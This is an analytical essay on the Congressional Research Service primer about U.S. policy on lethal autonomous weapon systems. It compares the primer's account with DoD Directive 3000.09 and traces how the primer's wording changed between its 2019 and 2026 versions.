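# The Congressional Research Service primer on U.S. policy toward lethal autonomous weapons

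## What the primer is and which policy it explains

"Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" is a brief of about two pages from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that does research for Congress. Kelley Sayler, a CRS analyst who covers military technology, writes it and has revised it repeatedly since 2019. It explains Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", to members of Congress and their staff. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It governs how the U.S. military designs, tests, approves and uses weapons that do some or all of their own targeting. An autonomous weapon is one that chooses and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on.

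### CRS and the In Focus format

By law, CRS works only for Congress. It owes the same objective research to committees and members of both chambers, whatever their party, according to the official description that West Texas A&M University reproduces in a library guide. In *The Library of Congress, Congressional Research Service*, a recruiting profile on the Hispanic National Bar Association's job site, the agency describes its experts as shared staff who examine all sides of an issue and help from the first thoughts about a bill, through hearings and floor debate, to oversight of the resulting law.

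Some CRS work is confidential, such as a memorandum for a single office, but reports go to thousands of legislative staff at once. An analyst usually decides to write a report, though a staffer's request can also prompt one, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on the independent archive EveryCRSReport.com. The primer's existence therefore doesn't show that any member of Congress asked for it.

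CRS publishes the primer in a format called In Focus. Taylor (2023), *Innovations in Support and Products*, a set of slides by a CRS manager, describes an In Focus as an executive-level handout for briefings, two pages long in two columns, which can accompany a longer report. CRS produced 282 new ones in 2022, about as many as its 279 new full reports. Sayler has two pages to cover the directive, which now runs to 24 pages, along with the diplomacy and the questions for Congress. CRS still treats the primer as its reference text on the subject. In an Insight (a format of 1,000 words or less) on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) referred readers to the primer for the underlying policy.

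Sayler was earlier a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank. CNAS's profile page, *Kelley Sayler*, lists an article with Paul Scharre arguing that the B-21 bomber should fly without a crew, and a piece on the spread of drones with Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Ben FitzGerald. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, and later published *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the directive's 2023 revision. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office behind that revision. Nothing suggests that these connections biased Sayler's primer, but they are a reason to check it against the directive itself and not only against what Scharre and Horowitz have said about it.

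EveryCRSReport.com exists because CRS did not publish all of its reports. In Focus briefs like this one were added to the official public site in March 2019, according to a Library of Congress announcement posted by infoDOCKET (2019). Since March 2025, anyone has also been able to search CRS products within Congress.gov, the official site for legislation, as Ferguson (2025) announced in *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*.

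Older versions remain available, so readers can compare the wording from year to year. Congress.gov holds the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), dated January 2, and EveryCRSReport.com holds the *Defense Primer* (2024), dated February 1. According to East Carolina University's library catalog record for another In Focus, the CRS site gives access to every version since 2018 under Public Law 115-141.

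### The parts of the primer

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), in its version of March 26, 2026, opens with a three-paragraph summary. Sayler first defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and explains that a military might want them because they could keep working where an enemy has jammed or cut communications. Contrary to a number of news reports, Sayler writes, U.S. policy does not prohibit developing or using LAWS. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any, but they have said that it may have to if its competitors do. The summary ends with issues this could raise for Congress, including oversight, defense spending and treaties.

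The primer's section on U.S. policy is its longest. Sayler covers the directive's history in two sentences, then describes its content under five headings: definitions, the role of the human operator, the weapons review process (mostly testing), senior-level review, and congressional notification. The last covers three recent defense laws that require the Pentagon to report to Congress on the directive and the weapons it governs.

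The primer then turns to diplomacy. Countries have discussed LAWS since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2017 the talks moved from informal meetings to a formal group of governmental experts. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban. The U.S. government does not support one, and Sayler quotes its argument that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Sayler gives similar space to the concerns behind the ban and does not take a side.

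The primer closes with five questions for Congress and a short list of further reading. One question is whether the United States should slow its own development of LAWS, accelerate it, or do neither. Others concern competitors' programs, ethics, possible restrictions, and whether current reviews and legal standards are good enough. The primer makes no recommendations, as one would expect from an agency that has to serve both parties.

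### What the 2012 directive was meant to prevent

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21, 2012. Its fairly narrow stated purpose is to assign responsibilities and set guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

The Federation of American Scientists picked out the key definitions within days. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or things the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The failures that could cause one include human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The drafters were therefore concerned about weapons hitting the wrong thing, and the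 text does not address whether a machine should make such decisions at all. That same summer the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

The directive relied mainly on an extra layer of approval. Weapons in a few listed categories could go through the ordinary procurement system. Any other weapon with autonomous functions needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary could waive most of these requirements in urgent cases. An amendment of May 8, 2017, which the Pentagon labeled administrative, updated office titles and references.

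### Ban or barrier

Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that readers misunderstood this directive in two opposite ways. It did not prohibit developing or using any weapon, but many people outside the Pentagon took it for a ban. The campaign group Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon has to renew, update or cancel all of its directives every ten years, but the time limit made this one look like a pause. Kahn also says the misreading helped give rise to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that wants a ban, but offers no evidence for this. In 2026, Sayler was still correcting the error in the second paragraph of the primer.

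Some Pentagon leaders had the opposite misunderstanding, according to Kahn, and treated the senior-level review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons of any kind. Kahn names none of them, so it is hard to tell how common the view was. It could easily have arisen from the old directive, which required certain programs to get approval without explaining how, Scharre told the news site Breaking Defense. A program manager would not necessarily have known whom to ask, Scharre said.

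The record of actual reviews is inconclusive. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The prospect of a review may have discouraged programs. There may also have been nothing to review, because the requirement applies only from the start of formal development, and even in 2023 the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments. When groups affiliated with Stop Killer Robots asked about past reviews in January 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons.

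### The 2023 reissue

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the new text, which took effect on January 25, 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to changes in the department, changes in the world, and the rule that directives need periodic renewal. Horowitz told reporters that the timing "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy".

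The document grew from 15 pages to 24, and much of the added length in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is about procedure. With a new one-page flowchart, a program manager can work out whether a weapon needs senior-level review:

1. Does an earlier review already cover the weapon, or will it attack only targets that a person has selected?
2. Is it a supervised defense of crewed platforms or bases against sudden or massed attack, aimed at equipment?
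3. Is it a supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again aimed at equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some electronic jamming does?

A weapon goes through ordinary procurement if the answer to any of the four questions is yes. Otherwise, the Pentagon may not develop or field it without the senior officials' approval.

The reissue also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group advises the military services on whether a weapon needs review and supports the officials who conduct one, but has no vote. In *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Horowitz described its job to Breaking Defense as putting "the paper package together" for the people who decide.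 Acquisition rules must now also make programs document why a weapon does not need senior-level review. This less visible change may matter as much as the working group because, as Scharre points out, nothing in the procurement process previously forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

Another addition ties the directive to the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2012 text predates the principles, and Scharre notes that it was unclear how the two policies fit together. The policies overlap only in part, because a weapon can be autonomous without using AI, and AI has many military uses outside weapons.

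Horowitz called all this "not a major policy change" and argued that the basic approach was sound. The same kind of senior official still made the final decision, weapons still had to leave room for human judgment, and the directive still did not prohibit any particular weapon. The aim was to get people inside and outside the Pentagon to read the policy the same way. Scharre agrees that the essence of the review is largely unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), on the opposite side of the debate, also found that the new directive "revises, but does not radically change" the old one, and judged it an inadequate response to the dangers.

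That is right about the structure of the policy. It is less right about some of the details, and the changes there do not all point the same way. Several tighten the rules:

- A weapon must now complete its attacks within a set area as well as a set time. Scharre reads this as ruling out weapons with no bounds in time and geography.
- A weapon that has already passed review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

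Others loosen them:

- Under the 2012 text, a supervised defensive system could skip senior-level review only if it protected a crewed base or was aboard the crewed platform it defended. The new text extends the exemption to weapons that defend a base or platform over a network from somewhere else, and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.
- Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected. Now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.
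- The 2012 text had a specific rule for weapons on uncrewed platforms that attack only targets a person has selected: if communications failed, they must not start choosing targets for themselves. The 2023 text has no such rule.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is probably the largest of these changes. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the whole revision was meant to give program managers a green light by showing them what they would have to do to win approval. If so, it was intended for the officials who had seen the policy as a barrier.

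Sayler's March 2026 primer explains the 2023 text. President Trump ordered another update in a memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11). Horowitz later told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters of the 2023 text had meant it to adapt to new technology.

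## How the primer's account compares with the directive

### Three categories of weapon

The 2023 directive classifies a weapon by who chooses its targets. Sayler correctly points out in the primer that the sophistication of the technology does not affect the classification. Under the Department of Defense's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

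A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as a person decides what to attack. A "specific target group" has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent after one column of tanks and autonomous when sent to attack any tank of that model.

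Sayler describes all three categories in the primer and adds their popular names: human "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop". Those names and the term "LAWS" come from the wider debate, not from the directive. Sayler writes that the directive "defines LAWS", then quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon system, which also covers non-lethal weapons. A jammer that picks out enemy radars and disables them would fit that definition. Using "LAWS" for all autonomous weapon systems is common shorthand. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also do it in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

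Sayler makes a more serious mistake about supervised weapons. According to the primer, the directive "contrasts" LAWS with them, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes them. This affects the primer's summary, which says that LAWS are not yet in widespread development and that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has any. If LAWS are the same as the directive's autonomous weapons, the government has confirmed that it has some. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a U.S. white paper for the UN talks, gives three examples of "defensive autonomous weapon systems": the Phalanx gun, which protects ships, and the Aegis and Patriot air defenses. The summary makes sense only if LAWS excludes supervised weapons, which is probably how officials use the term. But in that case the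 directive contains no definition of LAWS for Sayler to quote.

The primer also slightly misquotes the definition. Its version ends "by a human operator", which is the 2012 wording that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time. The 2023 text has "an operator". Human Rights Watch noticed the deletion, but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. Elsewhere in the primer, Sayler quotes passages that appear only in the 2023 text, so the document mixes two versions of the policy. Sayler was more careful in the Congressional Research Service's April Insight, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It puts the words "a human" in square brackets and uses the term "autonomous weapon systems", but it still makes the mistaken contrast with supervised weapons.

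### Software that chooses targets

Bondar and Mande's larger complaint is that people apply the definition, which describes a function, only to the drone or missile that does the damage. They hoped the update ordered in June 2026 would fix this. Software that commands many weapons at once can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. They would extend the definition to any "agent", whether inside a munition or the software directing one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

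Whether the directive covers such software depends on what the software does. If a program picks targets and fires weapons without a person's approval, the program and its weapons together would seem to count as an autonomous weapon system already. If the program is part of a weapon and only suggests targets for a person to approve, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the glossary says such weapons may include "cuing potential targets to operators" among their functions. But a separate program that recommends targets may not be part of any weapon system, in which case the directive excludes it.

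That last case looks like the real gap, and the definition CSIS published would not clearly close it, since a program that only gives advice does not engage targets. Bondar and Mande also say the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than their own definition. A House proposal addresses the gap more directly. It would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI used in "target development" and "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

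Sayler doesn't mention targeting software in the primer, even among the questions for Congress. The primer's opening definition is also narrower than the directive's on this point, because it describes a system that uses "an onboard weapon system" to destroy its target, and a command program running in a headquarters has no onboard weapon.

A 2026 essay, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In one example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. An operator selected the formation, but the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. The essay also describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack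 but are semi-autonomous because people have chosen to leave the final decision to an operator.

The directive addresses the Altius problem by basing its categories partly on intended use and barring commanders from operating a weapon in a way that would require senior-level review unless the weapon has passed that review. The rule is clear enough but hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to check, because a change of settings or orders could move a weapon from one category to another. For the scattered tanks, the directive has only the general requirement that a weapon stop or request more input if it cannot finish an attack as its commander and operator intended.

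### Judgment and control

The directive requires every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so Sayler quotes the 2018 white paper, in which the United States called it "a flexible term". The appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, a Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be more appropriate for that task.

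Sayler then distinguishes judgment from manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they do not have to operate it by hand. The directive does not use that wording, but the distinction is official policy, and the white paper illustrates it with two examples. In the first, an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever a computer recommends has control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. In the second, an Air Force safety system briefly takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, and does what the pilot would have wanted. According to the paper, the standard reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

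The primer is accurate here but could be blunter, because a reader could easily take "broader human involvement" to mean that someone will be watching when the weapon fires. Sayler explains in the Congressional Research Service Insight that the standard does not mean a human in the loop, and that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

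Sayler quotes a sentence about "adequate training" and doctrine as if it were a general requirement. In the directive, that sentence is on the list of things senior officials must verify before fielding, so it applies only to weapons that undergo senior-level review. A separate clause gives the military services a similar duty for all covered weapons, so the primer is right in substance.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. The objection seems right about the level, which is left vague intentionally. Who determines it is partly clear. For weapons that need senior-level review, three officials must verify that the design leaves enough room for human judgment. For other weapons, the services that build them are responsible for this.

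There is a good case for flexible wording. A rule that a person must approve every shot would make a Phalanx gun useless against a missile that arrives in seconds. A rule with exceptions for today's defensive guns would need rewriting as technology changed. The United States argued in 2018 that a weapon too indiscriminate to build now might later be safer for civilians than the alternatives. People can also exercise judgment before launch, for example by confining an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, which the white paper compares to shelling the same ground with artillery. Allies use similarly flexible language. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

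Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Human Rights Watch would prefer "meaningful human control", the more common phrase in international debate, and argues that control includes the mental judgment and the physical act. By that definition, the operator in the white paper's example, who presses the button without thinking, does not have control, so the example does not count against the proposal. The word "control" also does not require a rigid rule. The British position, also quoted in the article on The Cove, is "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

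The bigger drawback of a flexible standard is that outsiders have to trust the people who apply it. Nine months after the 2023 reissue, the Pentagon was still declining to discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to senior-level review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Internal rules may not be enough. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. That finding concerns AI guidelines, not human judgment, but the directive relies on the department to police itself on both.

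### Whether U.S. policy prohibits LAWS

Sayler's statement that U.S. policy does not prohibit LAWS is correct, and the policy's strongest critics read the directive the same way. Human Rights Watch complains that the directive "does not absolutely prohibit the development, production, and use of any autonomous weapons systems". The organization wants a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and the Pentagon could approve either kind under the directive.

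Although U.S. policy does not ban these weapons, one that needs senior-level review cannot go ahead without approval or a waiver. Every weapon must also pass a legal review, which could rule out a particular design under the law of war.

Just Security's essay goes further and takes the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't support that reading, because it sets out how to get approval but does not list what has been approved. The essay itself notes that the Pentagon has never said it isn't deploying such weapons.

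The term "U.S. policy" is also a little too broad, because the directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

### Testing and retesting

The directive requires realistic testing of hardware and software. Weapons must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must stop or request more input if they cannot finish an attack within its time and area limits. Sayler quotes this passage accurately but introduces it with the stronger 2012 verb, "ensure", which the 2023 text dropped from this clause. The directive's separate section on testing still uses "ensure", so Sayler's wording is a fair summary of the whole document.

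Sayler also quotes the requirement that weapons be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". This is less strict than it sounds, because the directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

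The primer is less reliable on retesting. Sayler writes that "any changes to the system's operating state", for example through machine learning, would require a weapon to go through testing again. In the directive, an operating state is the status of the system, and weapons move between states in normal use. The directive requires more tests when a system has a new or revised operating state, or changes in some other way after its initial operational testing. These tests are "appropriate and tailored", at the direction of the Pentagon's operational testing chief. Changes to how the system moves between states "may" require a test of the whole weapon. Sayler is right that old test results aren't enough once a weapon's software changes, but the directive does not require a full repeat of testing after every change.

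### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

Sayler correctly names the officials in both stages of senior-level review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding.

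The primer does not explain what changes between the two stages. Under the directive, officials in the first stage look mostly at the design and at plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, tests must have shown, among other things, that the military can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, including sending a prototype to war, but it does not include experiments or exercises.

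The primer's account of the waiver is also accurate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive senior-level review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole. The loophole is limited because the waiver covers only the approvals and the conditions attached to them. The general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment are in other parts of the directive and still apply. But a waiver removes the only step at which officials outside the weapon's own service must agree that those requirements have been met. Congress now requires notice of each waiver.

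The primer is misleading about exemptions from senior-level review. Sayler writes that this review "is required for covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" but does not explain "covered". Readers would naturally take it to mean every system except those the primer excludes earlier, such as mines and cyber weapons. But the directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior-level review, unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. It also exempts certain supervised defenses and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment. The primer mentions none of these exemptions, so a reader would think that the Pentagon's top officials must approve far more weapons than they do.

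### Four weapons under the rules

A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous and exempt. An operator chooses a target, such as an enemy tank, and launches the missile, which then guides itself to the target. Missiles that lock on only after launch also qualify as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

A supervised gun defending a crewed ship detects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it is exempt from senior-level review because it protects a crewed vessel from sudden or massed attack and fires at equipment. The Navy would need that review if it wanted the gun to select people as targets or to fire with nobody able to intervene.

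A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar of a certain type is autonomous, because the operator chose a type of target and not a specific group. The U.S. government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes this sort of use as engaging targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. The munition needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless an earlier approval covers it. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

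The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. A bomb that an operator steers to its target with a laser therefore falls into none of the directive's categories and needs no senior-level review.

| Weapon | Category in the directive | Does it need senior-level review? | What the primer implies about review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
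| Supervised gun on a crewed ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No | Yes |
| Munition that seeks its own targets | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Manually guided bomb | Outside the directive | No | No |

Both wrong answers come from the primer's one sentence about which weapons need review. Sayler could correct the sentence by removing "semi-autonomous" and adding that most supervised defenses against attacking missiles and drones are exempt.

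## What changed between the 2019 and 2026 versions

The primer's misleadingly broad sentence about which weapons need senior-level review first appeared in the May 2023 version, when Sayler rewrote that part to match the new directive. In earlier versions, Sayler wrote that the review applied to LAWS and to "certain types" of semi-autonomous and supervised weapons, so readers could tell that some weapons were exempt.

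Comparing versions shows what Sayler changed and roughly when, but usually not why, because the versions come without notes on the edits. Sometimes an outside event explains a change, as the new directive does here. Other edits have no obvious cause, so any explanation of them is a guess.

### The list of versions

CRS has published 15 numbered versions on 11 dates. The first 14 are listed in a copy of Congress.gov's version list on the *Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA* page of Longterm Wiki, an AI reference site. CRS published three versions on December 1, 2020, two on September 12, 2022, and two on December 17, 2024. The same-day replacements were probably corrections.

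| Version | Main changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2019 | First version | Unknown |
| December 1, 2020 | LAWS go from "generally do not yet exist" to "not yet in widespread development"; higher count of ban supporters; mention of a Pentagon handbook on reviews | Newer figures and reports about the handbook; otherwise unknown |
| November 17, 2021 | "Potential U.S. adversaries" become "U.S. competitors" in the summary | Unknown |
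| September 12, 2022 | Adds the directive's 2012 origin and the plan to update it | Officials' statements about the update |
| November 14, 2022 | Hedges on whether the U.S. is developing LAWS; new questions for Congress | Unknown |
| May 15, 2023 | New account of testing and review | The 2023 directive |
| February 1, 2024 | Hedges on whether the U.S. has LAWS; new part on notifying Congress | The 2024 NDAA for the notification; unknown for the hedge |
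| January 2, 2025 | Adds an annual report to Congress | The 2025 NDAA |
| March 26, 2026 | New statement on U.S. possession; adds the 2023 Political Declaration and notice of waivers; drops the question about the UN talks | The 2026 NDAA for the waivers; partly the Anthropic dispute |

CRS also issued a version on December 19, 2019, so some of the changes listed under December 2020 could be almost a year older. Likewise, the changes listed under January 2025 could date from the two versions issued in December 2024.

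The March 2026 version was still the latest on EveryCRSReport.com on June 9, 2026, and there is no sign of a later one. The primer therefore does not mention NSPM-11, which Trump issued ten weeks after that version. Sayler has kept writing on the subject in other formats. Targeted News Service, which circulates government documents, carried Sayler's Insight on the Anthropic dispute in October and, in November, another on the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, written with Daniel Gettinger.

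### Whether the United States has LAWS

The primer's summary has described U.S. possession of LAWS in three ways:

- **March 2019 to May 2023:** "the United States does not currently have LAWS in its inventory"
- **February 2024 and January 2025:** "the United States is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory"
- **March 2026:** senior officials "have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed LAWS"

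The 2019 wording is a claim about the American arsenal, the 2024 wording is about what the public knows, and the 2026 wording is about what officials have said. Each claim is easier to defend than the one before, but the changes in wording are not evidence that the United States acquired such weapons in the meantime.

Sayler had begun to hedge before 2024, in a different part of the primer. In March 2019, the account of senior-level review ended by stating that the United States was "not currently developing LAWS" and that "therefore, no weapon system has gone through the senior-level review process". In November 2022, Sayler changed this to "not currently known to be developing LAWS" and wrote that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the process. The version from two months earlier had neither qualification. For a while after the change, the primer still stated without qualification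 that the United States did not have LAWS.

The 2019 version was wrong to infer from the lack of a LAWS program that no weapon had been through the review. As Sayler had just explained, some semi-autonomous and supervised weapons also needed review. A Pentagon spokesperson provided better support for the conclusion in 2019, saying that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

Officials later stopped giving that kind of answer. They declined to discuss specific weapons in January 2023 and again nine months after the directive's reissue. The next version of the primer, in February 2024, was the first to hedge on whether the United States had LAWS. The Pentagon's silence may have contributed to that change, but the timing gives reason to doubt that it was the cause. The primer had hedged on whether the United States was developing LAWS before either refusal, and in May 2023, four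 months after the first one, Sayler still wrote that the country did not have them. Sayler may have received new information or simply decided that the old sentence was more confident than public evidence allowed.

In May 2023 Sayler also removed the statement about whether any weapon had been reviewed. From then until March 2026, the primer did not directly state whether the United States was developing LAWS. The 2026 summary covers both development and possession but omits that the Pentagon has declined to discuss reviews. Including this would be useful because the review is the main safeguard the primer describes.

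Returning to the 2019 wording would be hard to justify now. Just Security mentions reports of U.S. projects that could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. But the 2026 wording, "have not publicly confirmed," may lead readers to suspect a secret program, though Sayler offers no evidence of one.

The revisions have made the primer harder to cite. In February 2023, Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 CRS report for the statement that no weapon "is known" to have been reviewed. The primer first appeared in 2019, but the 2019 version stated without qualification that no weapon had been reviewed, and the "is known" wording dates from November 2022. Quotations on this point therefore need the date of the version.

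### Wording that has not changed

The opening definition of LAWS is the same in 2026 as in 2019, except that "use" has been corrected to "uses". All the versions in the table have the sentence beginning "Contrary to a number of news reports", which corrects the belief that U.S. policy prohibits LAWS. Sayler has never named the reports, so a reader in 2026 can't tell whether the mistake is recent or dates from the years after the 2012 directive.

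The phrase "not yet in widespread development" is almost as old. It replaced the 2019 statement that LAWS "generally do not yet exist", which was already doubtful if Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone counts as one. The newer phrase is safer, but so vague that it is hard to say what would make it false. Just Security describes two cases since then. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including Turkey's Kargu-2 drone, which some analysts considered fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes that. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Neither case shows that development is widespread, but a reader might now expect the primer to say which countries are developing what. Sayler still leaves this to the questions for Congress.

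Some of the wording that stayed the same is now out of date. The primer still uses "by a human operator" and "ensure" from the 2012 directive. Both were accurate in 2019, so they look like updates that Sayler missed. Sayler has also revised a companion brief on the UN talks several times, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Its February 2025 version (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes the definition with the current wording, "an operator", but the primer still had the 2012 wording 13 months later.

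### The review process after the 2023 reissue

The new directive took effect on January 25, 2023, but Sayler did not update the primer until May 15. Before that, it still stated that officials planned to release an updated directive by the end of 2022. The companion brief on the UN talks was revised on February 14.

Sayler eventually revised the primer thoroughly. The new version updated the list of officials who approve weapons, replacing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the vice chairman and explaining which under secretary takes part at each stage. Earlier versions had said only that the under secretary for acquisition or the one for research would be involved. The new version also covered limits on the area of an attack, enemy countermeasures, the Pentagon's AI principles and the new working group.

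Sayler also cut some useful information. Besides the "certain types" wording, the current primer omits the point that a waiver of senior-level review does not remove "the requirement for a legal review". That is still true, but a reader could now think otherwise. The primer also no longer mentions that the Pentagon was reportedly writing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the process. The directive's new flowchart and working group may have made the handbook less important, but the primer does not say whether the Pentagon finished it.

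The part on notifying Congress is the easiest change to explain because each addition cites the law that caused it. Until February 2024, the primer described only the Pentagon's internal checks. That month's version added the 2024 NDAA's requirement that the Pentagon tell the defense committees about changes to the directive. By January 2025, the primer also covered a required annual report to Congress on approved and deployed weapons, and in March 2026 Sayler added the requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

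### Diplomacy and calls for a ban

Sayler has updated the section on diplomacy much less. In 2019 the primer counted about 25 countries and 100 nongovernmental organizations in favor of a preemptive ban. By December 2020 the figures were 30 and 165, and they were unchanged in March 2026. The summary still refers to "a growing number of states" that want regulation or a ban.

The figure of 30 is now a poor guide to most governments' positions. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and only about a dozen that oppose one. The two figures measure different things, since a binding treaty could restrict some weapons and prohibit others without banning them all. The larger count also comes from a campaign group with a stake in the result. Even so, a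 congressional staffer who knew only the primer's figure would probably greatly overestimate how many governments share the U.S. position.

Until January 2025, Sayler also dated the UN experts' work to "2018 and 2019". In March 2026 Sayler removed the years but added none of the experts' later work. In November 2024 they had provisionally agreed to describe LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Sayler reported this in the companion brief within a few months and noted that it was close to the directive's definition. The primer still says only that there is "no agreed definition" in international use.

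That statement remains defensible. Horowitz and Kahn write in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that the negotiators have agreed on how to characterize these weapons but have not yet defined them. But the primer does not mention any progress by the experts.

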